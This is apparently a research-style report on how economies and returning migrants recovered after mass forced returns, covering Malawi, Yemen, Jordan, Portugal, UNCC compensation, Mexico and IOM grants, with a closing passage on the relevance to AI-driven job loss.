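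Averaging over everyone in a town hides gains and losses that cancel out. Diodato and colleagues found both because they separated the returnees' occupations from the others. A similar split between gains and losses probably also explains how deportations could reduce workers' pay while, according to another study of Mexico that Ambrosius and colleagues describe, firms in the affected places made higher profits and survived longer. That study's explanation is the returnees' skills, but lower wages alone would have raised profits.

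The studies offer only limited evidence on how long the losses lasted. About a million French settlers left Algeria in 1962, enlarging the French workforce by about 1.6%. Wages in the places that received them fell at first and took about 15 years to return to their earlier level, according to research that Bohnet and colleagues cite, so even temporary losses can last a third of someone's working life.

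## Did money brought home decide who recovered?

Savings alone do not explain who recovered. Most of the returnees described so far came home with little, and many Cambodians came home owing thousands of dollars. Malawi's miners received a lump sum when they came home in 1974 and 1975, because their employers had held back most of their pay until then. Some districts received much more of this money per returning worker than others, so economists could test whether it helped. It helped modestly and slowly. Over the next thirty years, more people in the districts that received more money left farming for other work. Yemenis expelled in 1990 brought home far more relative to local incomes, yet within two years about a quarter of Yemen's workforce had no job.

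### The mines, the crash and the deferred pay

South Africa's gold mines hired Malawian men through a recruiting agency, the Witwatersrand Native Labour Association (Wenela), which had stations across Malawi by the 1930s. Recruits signed on for two years and had to go home before signing again. The work required no schooling, and about 60% of the Malawian miners had none. It paid about two and a half times as much as the best wage job at home.

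Until 1967 a quota limited recruitment to less than 2% of working-age men, partly because European plantation owners had lobbied to keep their cheap labor. In August 1967 Malawi's president, Hastings Banda, agreed to a treaty with South Africa that removed the quota. Within about five years, the number of Malawians in the mines rose from 40,000 to more than 120,000. In April 1974 a Wenela plane carrying miners home crashed and killed 74 of them. Banda banned recruiting and recalled the men still in South Africa, and within two years no Malawians worked in the mines. He lifted the ban in 1977, after realizing how much the country depended on the miners for foreign currency. By then the mines had turned to South African workers, and the number of Malawian miners never recovered.

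Under the treaty, Wenela also held back about 60% of each miner's wages until he got home. This deferred pay made up 89% of the mine money that Wenela recorded going to Malawi. *Labor Migration, Capital Accumulation, and the Structure of Rural Labor Markets* (Dinkelman, Kumchulesi and Mariotti, 2024) uses the agency's monthly records to trace the deferred pay to individual districts. About $53 million arrived between 1967 and 1975, and between a fifth and a quarter of it came in the 19 months after the crash.

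A miner who finished a two-year contract collected between $130 and $295 in deferred pay, depending on the year. The recall cut many contracts short, so the average payout after the crash was $73 per returning worker, a little more than Malawi's average annual income per person of $63 in 1970. But a miner on the highest rate would have earned $73 in deferred pay every six months if he had stayed, and the ban ended that income.

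Compulsory saving helps researchers separate the effect of savings from the traits of people who choose to save. A family that puts money aside may also be healthier, better connected or more careful, and would probably have done better even without the savings. The miners could not choose how much to save, and none of them could have planned for the crash.

### How the study compares districts

How much a district received per worker depended partly on where its men were in their contracts in April 1974. A miner who had worked for twenty months had five times as many months of deferred pay waiting as one who had worked for four. Wages were also rising fast, so men who had signed on later earned more per month. Dinkelman and colleagues argue that these differences were close to random, and that districts with more money per worker would otherwise have developed much like the rest. They compare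 24 districts in the censuses of 1977, 1987, 1998 and 2008, using this equation separately for women and men:

Y_dt = Σₜ αₜ (Money_d × Decadeₜ) + κₜ + δ_d + λ (W_d × Trendₜ) + ε_dt

- Y_dt is the outcome in district d in census year t, such as the share of working women who farm.
- Money_d is the deferred pay that reached the district between May 1974 and November 1975, divided by the number of returning workers, in hundreds of dollars.
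- Decadeₜ marks the census year. The comparison year is 1977, when all the miners were home.
- αₜ is the answer: how much more the outcome had changed since 1977 for each extra $100 per returning worker.
- W_d × Trendₜ lets districts that started out with different literacy, population density, malaria risk or soil follow different trends.
- κₜ is the year constant, δ_d the district constant and ε_dt the unexplained remainder, as in the equation for Philippine provinces.

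Multiplying αₜ by 0.73 gives the effect of the average payout. The table shows the results in percentage points.

| Share of workers in each sector | Change by 1987 | Change by 1998 | Change by 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in farming | −0.7 | −2.7 | −3.2 |
| Women in services | +0.4 | +1.8 | +3.6 |
| Women in manufacturing | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Men in farming | −0.8 | −1.4 | +0.2 |
| Men in services | +0.3 | +1.3 | +0.5 |
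| Men in manufacturing | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.2 |

Women moved mostly into shops and trading, and to a lesser extent into personal and public services. Men moved into construction and retail, but by 2008 their shift out of farming had disappeared. The estimates are consistently larger for women than for men, though with only 24 districts, many of these differences could be due to chance.

These effects are small next to the national change, in which the share of working women who farmed fell from 94% in 1977 to 70% in 2008. Dinkelman and colleagues calculate that the payouts explain about 25% of the shift out of farming for women and 5.8% for men. But they add up the estimates for the three decades, and each estimate already measures the whole change since 1977. By the 2008 estimate alone, the payouts explain about 13% of the shift for women (3.2 of 24 percentage points) and none of it for men.

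Dinkelman, Kumchulesi and Mariotti (2017), an earlier working paper version with the same title, came closer to that for women. It compared districts that had sent equal numbers of miners but received different amounts of money because some had sent them earlier, when wages were lower. It attributed 17% of the shift out of farming to mine money for women and 5% for men. This amounts to about one new job outside farming for every $713 received.

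The quality of those jobs is harder to judge. In studies of similar countries, workers outside farming produce two to four times as much as farmers. But the censuses did not record pay, and much of the new work was small-scale trading and self-employment, which is usually informal. Economists studying Indonesia counted a move into informal work as a decline in job quality, whereas in Malawi it was probably an improvement, because the alternative was farming a small plot by hand.

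### Where the money went

Families seem to have spent the payouts on houses and schooling rather than on farming. Ten years after the crash, the share of homes with both a durable roof and durable walls had risen by about 4 percentage points more in a district with the average payout. The average share was only about 12%. The number of hoes and cattle per household did not clearly change. The better houses gave builders work, and some of the houses became shops or bars. Girls who were of primary school age around the time of the payouts completed about 0.15 more years of school, and they reached working age in the 1980s and 1990s, when women's move into services was speeding up.

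The evidence on wealth is weaker. In a 1992 household survey, families in the districts that had received more money owned more cars and had better access to electricity and clean water. But the difference in the survey's overall wealth index was so uncertain that it could easily be zero.

### What the comparison leaves out

Because every district in the study lost its mine jobs, comparing districts shows what money did after the loss but not how much harm the loss did. The year constants absorb any damage that the end of mining did to the whole country. A district with a large payout may have done better than its neighbors but still worse than it would have with the mines open. Dinkelman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the move into services would have been larger if migration had continued, or would not have happened at all.

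They also could not check whether employment in the high-money and low-money districts had been changing at the same rate beforehand, because censuses before 1977 did not record which sector African workers were in. They tested population growth instead and found no difference between the two groups before 1966. This is somewhat reassuring, but the 2017 version, which counted money from the whole migration period, found that high-money districts had been growing more slowly before the mines expanded. If those districts were then catching up, their growth could be mistaken for an effect of the money.

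The measure of money per worker also has a weakness. Nobody counted returning miners by district, so the economists estimated them by multiplying the number of men in each district who had ever worked abroad by the national share who came back between 1974 and 1977. A district whose men had mostly gone to Rhodesia years earlier would therefore appear to have many returning miners and little money for each. The measure would then partly reflect where men had migrated, not only how far into their contracts they were.

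With 24 districts, tests for such problems are weak. In one test, districts where more men had no cash wage in 1966 received less money per worker. A typical difference in that share went with $179 less per worker, more than twice the average payout. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance, and the main results hold when the economists let such districts follow their own trends. The finding that women moved into services is believable, but the exact size of the shift is uncertain.

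### Schooling, and which part came from the jobs

Dinkelman and Mariotti (2016), in *The Long-Run Effects of Labor Migration on Human Capital Formation*, examined whether children got more schooling in places where mine jobs were easiest to get. They measured access by the number of Wenela recruiting stations in each district in 1937. Each extra station was associated with about 1,500 more migrants between 1966 and 1977. They compared the schooling of adults who had been too old for primary school in 1967 with that of younger adults, in districts with more and fewer stations.

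Twenty years after the mine jobs ended, people who had been of school age during those years had between 4.8% and 6.9% more schooling for each extra station. The percentages are large partly because adults averaged only about 2.5 years of school. School fees for three children cost about 12% of a farm worker's annual wage, so extra cash could easily determine whether a child went to school.

The two ends of that range belong to different groups of children, as the earlier working paper, Dinkelman and Mariotti (2015), explains:

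- Children born from 1954 to 1963 were of primary school age while mine jobs were growing. They gained 0.12 years of school per station, or 4.8%.
- Children born from 1964 to 1973 were under ten when the ban came. They gained 0.18 years, or 6.9%.
- Children born from 1974 to 1978 started school after the payouts had ended. They also gained, but less than the group before them.

All three figures compare districts that had easy access to mine work with districts that did not, and the money behind them was mine wages, so the 6.9% is not evidence that losing the jobs helped. The ban changed the timing, because fathers were away while the jobs lasted, and some children probably had to do their work, whereas after the recall families had the fathers and a lump sum at once. Slightly more money also arrived per resident each year after the crash than before it, which could explain the larger gain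 without any change in children's work. The groups also overlap, because children born between 1964 and 1968 had reached school age before the plane crashed.

Evidence from only a few districts supports the idea that children did the work of absent men. Between 1968 and 1977, the share of children aged 10 to 14 who worked fell by 1.3 percentage points per station in districts without large tea, tobacco, cotton or sugar estates. It rose in districts with estates, where tenant families had to meet production quotas. More young children went to work in the Philippines, where the money simply stopped.

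The two Malawian studies differ on who gained. Dinkelman and Mariotti found equal gains for boys and girls from access to mine jobs. The 2024 study of the payouts found a clear gain only for girls. The difference may come from the studies' methods, or from families spending a sudden lump sum on daughters they would otherwise have kept at home.

### Yemen after 1990

Yemen's returnees had savings too, but they left much of their wealth behind. Saudi Arabia gave Yemenis two months to find a Saudi sponsor or business partner, and most sold their assets instead. MERIP's *Yemeni Workers Come Home* (1993), based on fieldwork in the summer of 1992, describes one migrant, Hammoud Husayn, who sold three rental properties in Riyadh for 40,000 Saudi riyals, though they were valued at 275,000. Yemen's government put the returnees' lost assets at $7.9 billion, though it had reasons to set the figure high.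 The returnees still brought home $1.36 billion.

At first, the money migrants brought home supported their families. Single men went back to their villages and spent freely for a while, as migrants on home visits had always done. In the past, migrants had then found work or set up a business, but now hundreds of thousands were trying to do so at the same time. Unemployment rose from about 4% to 25%, and reached 40% among returnees. By 1992, 35% of people lived in poverty, up from 15%, and food prices had more than tripled.

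Many returnees put their savings into the same few businesses. Nearly everyone who could bring a vehicle home did so, and the cities soon had too many taxis for the number of passengers. One returnee, Salih, had earned about 3,000 Saudi riyals ($800) a month as a driver and carpenter. After 18 months without work, with his savings gone, he became a guard for 3,500 Yemeni riyals a month, less than $120 at the market exchange rate.

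The returnees who did best had invested at home before the crisis. 'Abdallah Yahya, a salesman in Riyadh, had sent money for years to his brother, who put it into their electrical parts business in Sanaa, the capital. Others had built houses with shops on the ground floor. But only 11.5% of returnees owned a home in Yemen, and more than half had nowhere to go. Tens of thousands of families ended up in camps, many around the port of Hudayda.

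### Jordan after 1990

The Jordanians and Palestinians who came from Kuwait had more money and much more education than the Yemeni returnees. *Consequences of the Forced Mass Repatriation of Migrant Communities* (Van Hear, 1992) cites surveys in which 15% of returnees had university degrees. More than half of the Jordanian and Palestinian community in the Gulf had gone to secondary school or beyond. In Yemen, 45% of returnees could not read.

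One estimate put this community's deposits and other assets in Kuwait at $2.9 billion, though Van Hear thought that might be far too high. Savings were also very uneven. One survey found that 35% of returnees had none, and another found a third of families below the poverty line. At first, many of those with money in Kuwaiti banks could not withdraw it. Van Hear suggests the delay may have helped the country, since releasing all the money at once could have driven up prices.

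The return initially hurt Jordan's labor market badly. Unemployment was just under 17% before the crisis, and returnees added about 8 percentage points. Some engineers and doctors started working for themselves, while others took jobs in hotels and restaurants. But in 1992 Jordan's economy grew by more than 10%, led by house building, as returnees settled and Kuwait released their deposits. Le Troquer (1999), in *From Kuwait to Jordan*, concludes that the return strained the country's resources but also stimulated its economy.

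### Savings against the other explanations

If savings had decided who recovered, Yemen should have done better than Malawi. The comparison is rough because the figures for Yemen cover the first two years after the migrants returned, and those for Malawi cover thirty.

| | Malawi, 1974–75 | Yemen, 1990 | Jordan, 1990–92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money brought home | $73 per returning worker | About $1,400–1,700 per returnee, children included | Up to about $9,700 per returnee, children included, if the $2.9 billion is right |
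| Money as a share of one year's national income | About 2–3% | About 19% | Up to about 46% |
| Education of the migrants | About 60% of miners had none | 45% could not read | More than half had secondary schooling |
| Home economy at the time | Growing about 6% a year | Stagnant, with large losses of aid | In crisis, then growing fast |

The shares of national income are the payments divided by figures from Van Hear and the Malawi studies. Even if these shares are off by half, Yemen received several times as much as Malawi relative to national income. But Yemen's economy had little use for the money or the workers. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Iraq had cut off aid and oil, the remittances that had supported shops and builders had stopped, and the country had been formed from two states only a few months earlier. Malawi's estates were expanding and hiring, so although they paid poorly, not all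 the returning miners had to create their own jobs.

The case for savings is stronger in Jordan, though several other things changed there at the same time. The Washington Institute's *Jordan's Economic Upturn* (2003), an American think tank brief, reports that in 1989 the country had less than $100 million in foreign reserves and a budget deficit above 25% of GDP. An economy recovering from such a deep slump would probably have grown quickly for a while anyway. The brief also describes a reform program that began in 1992 and cut tariffs and opened up trade.

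The returnees may even have helped bring about reform in Jordan. Nowrasteh, Forrester and Blondin (2020), in *How Mass Immigration Affects Countries with Weak Economic Institutions*, compared Jordan with a weighted mix of similar countries and found that its economic institutions, such as its rules on trade and property, improved markedly after the influx and stayed better. The method cannot easily separate the returnees' influence from that of the debt crisis, which was already pushing Jordan toward reform.

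Timing helps somewhat in choosing between these explanations. Tariff cuts and better institutions take years to create jobs, whereas families who need somewhere to live can start building as soon as they get their money. The building boom of 1992 therefore looks like a result of savings, and reform could have contributed more to the growth of later years. The effects of skills and savings are harder to separate, because the engineers and doctors were also the people with savings.

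Ghana's experience after 1983 suggests that returnees can also recover through farm work. Van Hear found little evidence of how much money the expelled Ghanaians brought home, and a year after the expulsion 30% of the working-age returnees were still without work. But by 1985 about 450,000 returnees were farming. Rural Ghana was short of labor, the rains had returned after the 1983 drought, and foreign lenders had begun to finance the country's recovery. National income per person fell by 4.1% a year between 1980 and 1984, then grew by 1.4% a year from 1985 to 1988. Van Hear credits the returnees with part of the revival, though the rain and the loans could account for much of it.

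Yemen's returnees had no such outlet. Before emigrating, 52% had worked on farms, but fewer than 4% planned to go back to farming.

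## What did governments do for returning workers, and what worked?

Portugal's government rented hotels for its half million returnees, lent them money and gave some of them public jobs. Other governments have asked for more notice, paid compensation, offered business loans and grants, or opened reception centers. Most of them published what they spent and how many people they reached, but very few found out whether the help made a difference.

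Suppose an agency trains 100 returnees and 60 find work. If 50 of 100 similar returnees find work without the training, the training added only 10 jobs, though the agency will probably report 60. Measuring the real effect requires a comparison group, and of the responses below, only business grants have been studied with one.

| Response | Case | Cost | People reached | Delay | Comparison group |
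|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Philippines, 2005 | None | None, because Japan refused | – | No |
| Housing, credit, public jobs | Portugal, from 1975 | About 5% of national income | 71,680 in hotels and other lodging at the end of 1976 | Lodging soon after arrival | No |
| Compensation | People who fled Iraq and Kuwait, 1990–91 | $3.15 billion in fixed sums | 852,499 successful claims | 4 to 10 years | No |
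| Loans and training | Philippines and Kerala | Loans and subsidies | Administrative counts only | Varies | None known |
| Reception | Mexico, since 2025 | About $110 in cash each, plus services | 189,830 by March 2026 | On arrival | No |
| Business grants | Ethiopia, returnees of 2018–21 | $1,110–2,650 each | 281 recipients in the main comparison | Nine months or more for some | Yes |

### Asking for more time

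Delaying a closure costs the home government nothing, but the destination country has to agree. Japan refused the Philippines' request for a transition period before the 2005 visa rules. According to BusinessMirror, the new rules required entertainers to have two years of training and two years of professional experience outside Japan. Most of the Filipino women had never worked abroad before, few of their families could pay for a two-year course, and the Philippines had too few schools offering one.

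Even a two-year delay would therefore have helped few of them qualify, and its main value would have been the extra pay. At 2004 wages, a contract of just under five months paid up to about $9,000, so two or three more contracts could have cleared debts or funded a different move. The training centers, clinics, travel agencies and costume makers that depended on the trade would also have had time to find other customers.

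Notice was more useful during Saudi Arabia's 2013 amnesty, because a worker with the wrong sponsor could use the time to find the right one, whereas a 25-year-old who had not finished high school could not become a certified performer by waiting. We can't measure how much notice helped in either case, because everyone affected by a closure gets the same notice, leaving no comparison group.

### Hotels, loans and public jobs in Portugal

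Portugal organized an airlift in 1975 and 1976, with help from several other countries, and set up an agency, the IARN, to support people once they landed. It also limited who could come through a 1975 nationality law, which required people from the colonies to prove European ancestry as far back as their grandparents to get a Portuguese identity card.

The agency rented whatever tourist lodging was vacant, including some luxury hotels. In their 2023 draft, Bohnet and colleagues report that 71,680 returnees, about 15% of all returnees, were living in hotels, campsites and holiday rentals in December 1976. The number fell to 32,584 a year later and 18,087 a year after that. The government also gave cheap credit to small businesses and hired returnees as civil servants.

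The program took up 11% of government spending in 1976, according to the 2021 version of the paper by Bohnet and colleagues, and about 5% of national income over 1974–76. Returnees were about 5% of the population, so the program spent at least a year's average national income on each of them. If it spent 5% of all three years' income combined, the figure is about three years' average income each.

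It is harder to say how many returnees got public jobs. The public sector's share of employment rose from 13.4% in 1973 to 23.7% in 1976, or by around 400,000 jobs in a workforce of nearly four million. That is more than the roughly 340,000 returnees of working age. Most of the increase must have had another source, most obviously the nationalization of industries after the revolution.

The Portuguese often remember the program as a success, but no one seems to have compared returnees who got loans or posts with similar ones who did not. The hotels emptied quickly, and only about 3% of the returnees are thought to have emigrated again. The government closed the IARN in 1981 and passed the remaining cases to the ordinary social security system. But the returnees had schooling and relatives in Portugal, and might have done well with much less help.

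### Fixed payments to people who fled Iraq and Kuwait

Around two million people left Iraq and Kuwait in the seven months after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. In May 1991 the UN Security Council created the UN Compensation Commission (UNCC) to pay for the damage at Iraq's expense. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 3 November 1994 from the President of the Governing Council* (1994) gives the reasoning behind the UNCC's simplest payments, known as category A, and includes the first report of the panel that judged them.

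Anyone who had left between August 2, 1990, and March 2, 1991, could claim $2,500, or $5,000 for a family. Those who gave up the right to claim for anything else could get $4,000, or $8,000 for a family. Claimants had to show that they had left and when, but not what they had lost.

The panel explained this low standard of proof by the modest sums, the huge number of claimants, and the difficulty of obtaining or keeping documents while fleeing. Fixed sums also made it possible to process most claims by computer. Governments entered the claims into software that the commission supplied and submitted them on diskettes. Staff then matched them against arrival and departure records from governments and international organizations. This settled more than 99% of the first 53,845 claims without the panel having to read a claimant's own evidence.

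The higher sum probably reduced the workload further, because someone who had lost $3,000 in belongings was better off taking $4,000 at once than proving the loss in category C, which covered individual losses of up to $100,000.

| | Category A: fixed sums | Category C: losses up to $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims filed | 923,158 | 1,738,237 |
| Successful claims | 852,499 | 672,452 |
| Amount claimed | $3.46 billion | $11.50 billion |
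| Amount awarded | $3.15 billion | $5.19 billion |
| Average award | About $3,700 | About $7,700 |

Category C, which required claimants to prove a loss, had a much lower success rate than category A, mostly because of a single file from Egypt's central bank. The file contained about 1,240,000 workers' claims, chiefly for money sent home from Iraq that never arrived, and 223,817 of them succeeded, for an average of about $380. About 90% of the other half million or so claims succeeded, roughly the same rate as in category A, though for less than half of the money claimed. The main drawback of individual proof was delay. UNCC's *Category "A" Claims (Claims for Departure from Iraq or Kuwait)* lists regular reports up to a sixth batch in October 1996, while UNCC's *Category C* dates the end of processing for that category to June 1999.

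Payments were slow even though the panel judged claims quickly once it started. The commission sent out claim forms in December 1991, but the panel began judging claims only in June 1994. In October 1994 the commission approved the first 53,845 claims, worth $185.5 million, but could not pay them because its fund was nearly empty. The money was supposed to come from a share of Iraq's oil revenue, and Iraq exported almost no oil until the end of 1996.

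The commission therefore paid every successful individual up to $2,500 before any company or government received anything, as UNCC's *Priority of Payment and Payment Mechanisms* sets out. This first round paid more than $3 billion to about 1.5 million people. It was still under way in October 1997, when MEES's *UNCC Awards $568Mn To Gulf War Claimants* (1997) reported that 228,575 category C claimants would get about $2,500 each for the time being. By then they had been home for more than six years. The commission finished paying the regular claims in both categories in September 2000.

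Home governments had six months to distribute the compensation. According to UNCC's *Distribution of Compensation Awards by Submitting Entities*, the commission suspended payments to governments that failed to report on distribution or to return undistributed money. About $50 million was never paid, mainly because nobody could find the claimants by a final deadline in 2006.

Researchers do not appear to have compared families that received a payment with similar families that did not. The money came too late to help in the first years. The commission had not yet approved any claims during Jordan's building boom of 1992, so the payments cannot explain it. The scheme also covered only people who had left Iraq or Kuwait, so the Yemenis who left Saudi Arabia during the same crisis had no claim.

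### Loans and training in the Philippines and Kerala

The Philippines and the Indian state of Kerala, which have both sent workers to the Gulf for half a century, rely on business loans. Since 2011, Philippine state banks have offered returning workers loans of up to 2 million pesos (about $45,000 in 2011). Workers who come home in distress can get a livelihood package worth up to 20,000 pesos, along with some training. Kerala pays 15% of the cost of a returnee's new business, up to 300,000 rupees, and part of the interest on the loan for the first four years.

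The evidence on these schemes is administrative data, such as the number of loans approved and the amounts lent. There seems to be no evaluation of either scheme that compares borrowers with similar returnees who did not borrow. Loan counts are an especially poor substitute for such a comparison, because banks choose applicants with good plans and collateral, who would probably have done better than average anyway. A loan is also a risk for a family that still owes money for the journey abroad. Many Cambodian returnees in 2025 needed their existing repayments suspended more than they needed new credit.

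### Mexico's reception program

Mexico began its program, *México te Abraza* ("Mexico Embraces You"), when President Trump took office in January 2025. Officials meet deportees on arrival and offer them a bed, food, transport to their home towns, health care and help registering for work. *Presupuesto 2025 para la Estrategia "México te Abraza", Atención de Personas Repatriadas* (2025), a note from CEFP, the research office of Mexico's lower house, lists a payment card loaded with 2,000 pesos (about $110) and access to existing welfare programs, such as pensions and student grants.

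By March 18, 2026, the program had assisted 189,830 people, including 154,072 who came by land, according to the interior secretary (Monroy, 2026, *México te Abraza Program has Repatriated 189,830 Mexicans*). If all of them received a card, the cash came to about 380 million pesos, or $21 million. By the time 145,000 people had arrived, the government had also counted 846,000 "support services" from nine centers, nearly six per person (Mexico Business News, 2025, *Mexico Wins Issuer of the Year / 145,000 Mexicans Repatriated*). That count measures how busy the centers were and doesn't show how people fared after they left.

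Employers had offered 70,500 vacancies to returnees by autumn 2025, according to *Trump’s immigration crackdown could have a silver lining for Mexico* (Mexico News Daily, 2025), an opinion column that draws on a business council's report. Hiring was far lower, at least early on. Mexico's social security institute said on June 3 that about 1,900 people had formal jobs through the program (IMSS, 2025). If deportees arrived at a steady rate, around 60,000 had come by then, so the program had placed about 3% of them. Others may have found work on their own.

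The column blames a mismatch between where people arrived and where the jobs were. Border cities in Tamaulipas received about 33,000 people, but employers offered only 1,187 jobs in that state. Nuevo León had 10,092 jobs but was not among the main states of arrival. This comparison overstates the problem, because many deportees cross the border in Tamaulipas and the program pays for them to travel on. The column also names nine states that most returnees come from. Five of them, including Jalisco and Guanajuato, are among the ten states with the most vacancies and had about 24,300 vacancies between them. The other four, Michoacán, Veracruz, Oaxaca and Chihuahua, had 2,000 or fewer each, and people going home to those states faced a real shortage.

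Low pay probably also kept some people away. Unskilled wages in the United States are 7 to 14 times those in Mexico by the column's estimates, and the lowest-paid vacancies offered about $450 a month. The government has since added to the benefits. In June 2026 it issued rules for enrolling returnees and their families in the main social security system, according to Pérez-Llorca's *IMSS* (2026), a law firm's briefing. All the evidence so far is administrative, and nobody has compared participants with similar people outside the program.

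Guatemala has much more detailed research on its returnees. The Migration Policy Institute (2026), an American research organization, surveyed more than 12,000 cases and ran 22 focus groups while the country was introducing a new reception plan. Its researchers warn that the study does not evaluate the plan's effectiveness, because they gathered the data during the rollout. Everyone surveyed had also received help, so the survey can describe what returnees need but cannot show what the help achieved.

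### Business grants in Ethiopia, Somalia and Sudan

The best evidence on any of these responses comes from a program in 26 African countries, funded by the European Union and run by the International Organization for Migration (IOM), a UN agency. It brought home stranded migrants, many of them in Libya, and then usually helped them start a small business. Migration Information Source's *Migration Interrupted* reports a budget of €603 million for 2017 to 2023 and more than 134,000 people helped to return. That is about €4,500 each, although the money also paid for other activities, such as information campaigns. These were mostly people whose journey had failed, so they are less like the Ethiopians whom Saudi police deported in 2013 than they might seem.

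*Returning Home* (Barnett, Pinney and colleagues, 2023) is an evaluation for IOM of the program in Ethiopia, Somalia and Sudan. The researchers scored each returnee from 0 to 1 on an index combining answers about income, debt, food, housing, access to health care, safety, signs of distress and plans to leave again. They treated 0.66 as the threshold for successful reintegration.

Aid in Ethiopia was slow, which made it possible to compare returnees who had received it with those still waiting. Some had received their equipment or stock, worth between $1,110 for fattening livestock and $2,650 for a construction business. Others had registered but were still waiting when the interviewers called. A third group had so far received only an emergency cash advance of about $133 during the pandemic. The interviewers asked everyone about their situation at the time of the call and three months after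 they came home.

| Returnees in Ethiopia | Score three months after return | Score when interviewed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received business aid (281) | 0.49 | 0.68 | +0.19 |
| Still waiting (268) | 0.48 | 0.56 | +0.08 |
| Received only the cash advance (229) | 0.55 | 0.64 | +0.09 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is 0.19 − 0.08 = 0.11, far too large to be due to chance. Returnees who received aid also caught up with neighbors of similar age, sex and education who had never migrated. The cash advance made no detectable difference, but it was small and IOM gave it to people it judged especially vulnerable.

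The 0.11 probably overstates what the grants did. Barnett and colleagues point out that people who had received aid had probably been home longer than those still waiting, and returnees do better with time as they rebuild contacts and find work. Each person described their situation at two dates, which were 9 to 47 months apart. If scores rise steadily and the aided group had been home twice as long, time alone would have raised its score by 0.16, leaving only 0.03 of its gain for the grants. The evaluation does not report the figures needed to check this. The starting scores also rely on memory, and a person whose shop is doing well may remember the first months differently from one who is still waiting for aid.

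The choice of pass mark also matters. IOM's program used 0.5, which the evaluators say has no empirical basis. By that standard, the average returnee still waiting for business aid had already reintegrated.

In Somalia every returnee in the sample had received business aid, so there were no unaided returnees to compare them with. Their scores rose by 0.16 and overtook those of non-migrants. The evaluators could test the effect of adding cash, because returnees from Libya also got $200 a month for six months from the UN refugee agency. Their scores rose no faster than those of other returnees. The groups were small, with 112 and 67 people, and the cash had stopped before many of the interviews, so it may have helped families eat during those six months without having a lasting effect.

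In Sudan, scores fell slightly despite the aid. Protests, inflation and floods were making life harder for everyone, and without an unaided group to compare against, nobody can tell whether the grants kept scores from falling further. Sudanese returnees scored higher than their neighbors from the start. The evaluators suspect this is because people who had escaped from Libya rated their lives more generously, which is a reason to distrust the parts of the index that rely on how people feel.

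### What the pandemic revealed about the grants

The same evaluation used COVID-19 as a second test. In late 2021 its interviewers asked 1,843 returnees in the three countries about their lives just before the pandemic, at the worst point and at the time of the call. People who had received business aid earlier saw smaller initial declines on six of eight measures of well-being, but the aid did not speed up recovery on any measure. More than 60% of the self-employed had to close during the lockdowns, and many people ate or sold the stock in their shops to get by.

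The grants seem to have worked as a reserve that families could use once. The Bangladeshi families who had won visas to Malaysia had a similar experience, except that a shop's stock was easier to turn into food than a house or a child's schooling. Business training, the most common form of help besides grants, made no detectable difference to the fall or the recovery. Moving into farming helped, and more than a third of returnees did so, including some in Somali cities.

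How IOM delivered the aid also mattered in Sudan. At first it bought the goods itself after collecting three quotes, which took a long time. Later it paid suppliers or returnees directly by mobile phone. People helped by either newer method suffered less on seven of the eight measures. IOM introduced the methods at different times, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but faster payment is the most likely explanation.

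### Evaluations without a comparison group

From 2017 to 2023, Germany's development ministry supported people who had returned from Germany to 13 countries, also mostly by helping them start businesses. Erler, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Return and Reintegration*, interviewed 120 of them in Ghana, Morocco and northern Iraq for DEval, Germany's official institute for evaluating development aid. They used process tracing, following each person through the steps the program was supposed to lead to, from counseling and training to opening a business and making a profit, to find where progress stopped.

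One in seven recipients of business support had set up a profitable business. Most of the businesses never made a profit, and many failed within six months. More than two-thirds of those interviewed could barely support themselves, or not at all, an average of 3.6 years after returning. Training often lasted only a few hours, with no systematic follow-up.

This design cannot show how many people would have succeeded without help, but it does put an upper limit on the effect of the support. If only one in seven had a profitable business, the support created profitable businesses for at most one in seven, and for fewer if some would have managed alone. This limit applies only to the people interviewed, who were not a random sample.

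These findings are typical. Kuschminder, Tan and colleagues reviewed 46 sources in *The Effects of Assisted Return Programmes on Sustainable Reintegration* (2026) and found short-term relief, but little evidence of longer-term effects, and that evidence was relatively weak. Cash on arrival helped with immediate expenses but did not necessarily lead to a lasting income. Only two of the sources were purely quantitative, and the 34 that explained how they measured reintegration used 20 different methods. In 23 sources, IOM helped the researchers find returnees to interview, so people who had lost touch with the agency or left again were probably underrepresented.

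Randomized trials would give much better evidence, and at least one has tested grants to people in a similar position. The International Rescue Committee's *Re:BUiLD RCTs in Uganda and Kenya Reveal What Works for Refugee Entrepreneurs* reports a trial that followed 2,600 people in Kampala, Uganda's capital, for 24 months. Cash grants produced large gains that persisted. But the participants were refugees and their Ugandan neighbors who all ran a business or wanted to, whereas IOM and the German program offered a business to almost everyone, including people who would have preferred a job.

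Because so many of these businesses fail, the Migration Policy Institute's *Private-Sector Engagement* argues for helping more returnees into jobs with existing employers. That is sensible, but the evidence on job matching is even weaker. Cambodia's labor ministry counted hundreds of thousands of returnees in work but did not show how many found jobs because of its help. The Swiss organization Swisscontact tests returnees to El Salvador and Guatemala on skills they learned abroad and certifies them. Swisscontact's *Central America* reports that certification helped 62% of 417 returnees back into the labor market, and its *Nuevas Oportunidades* counts 963 certificates and 253 new businesses. Neither page gives the share of uncertified returnees who found work over the same period, so certification could have had a very large effect or none. DEval plans to measure how a related Swisscontact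 project, which offers Central American returnees certification, training and counseling, affects their welfare.

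## How far does this evidence carry over to job loss caused by AI?

No country has yet lost jobs to AI nearly as fast as Cambodia's migrants lost theirs, so any comparison is between past events and forecasts. Economists looking for a precedent usually choose competition from Chinese imports or earlier waves of automation. Applying the evidence from returning migrants to AI is an inference, and it holds better for some parts of the problem than for others.

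### Where AI job loss stood in late 2026

Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) reports that American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0% because the workforce shrank by about 178,000 that month, and it had shrunk by 1 million over the year. Some of that decline probably comes from the drop in immigration, so the low unemployment rate is little evidence of whether laid-off Americans found new work.

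Layoffs that companies blame on AI are a small part of all layoffs. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 of them between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). A government survey found that 7.4 million workers were displaced for all reasons from 2023 to 2025, or about 206,000 a month (Lichtenberg, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, 2026).

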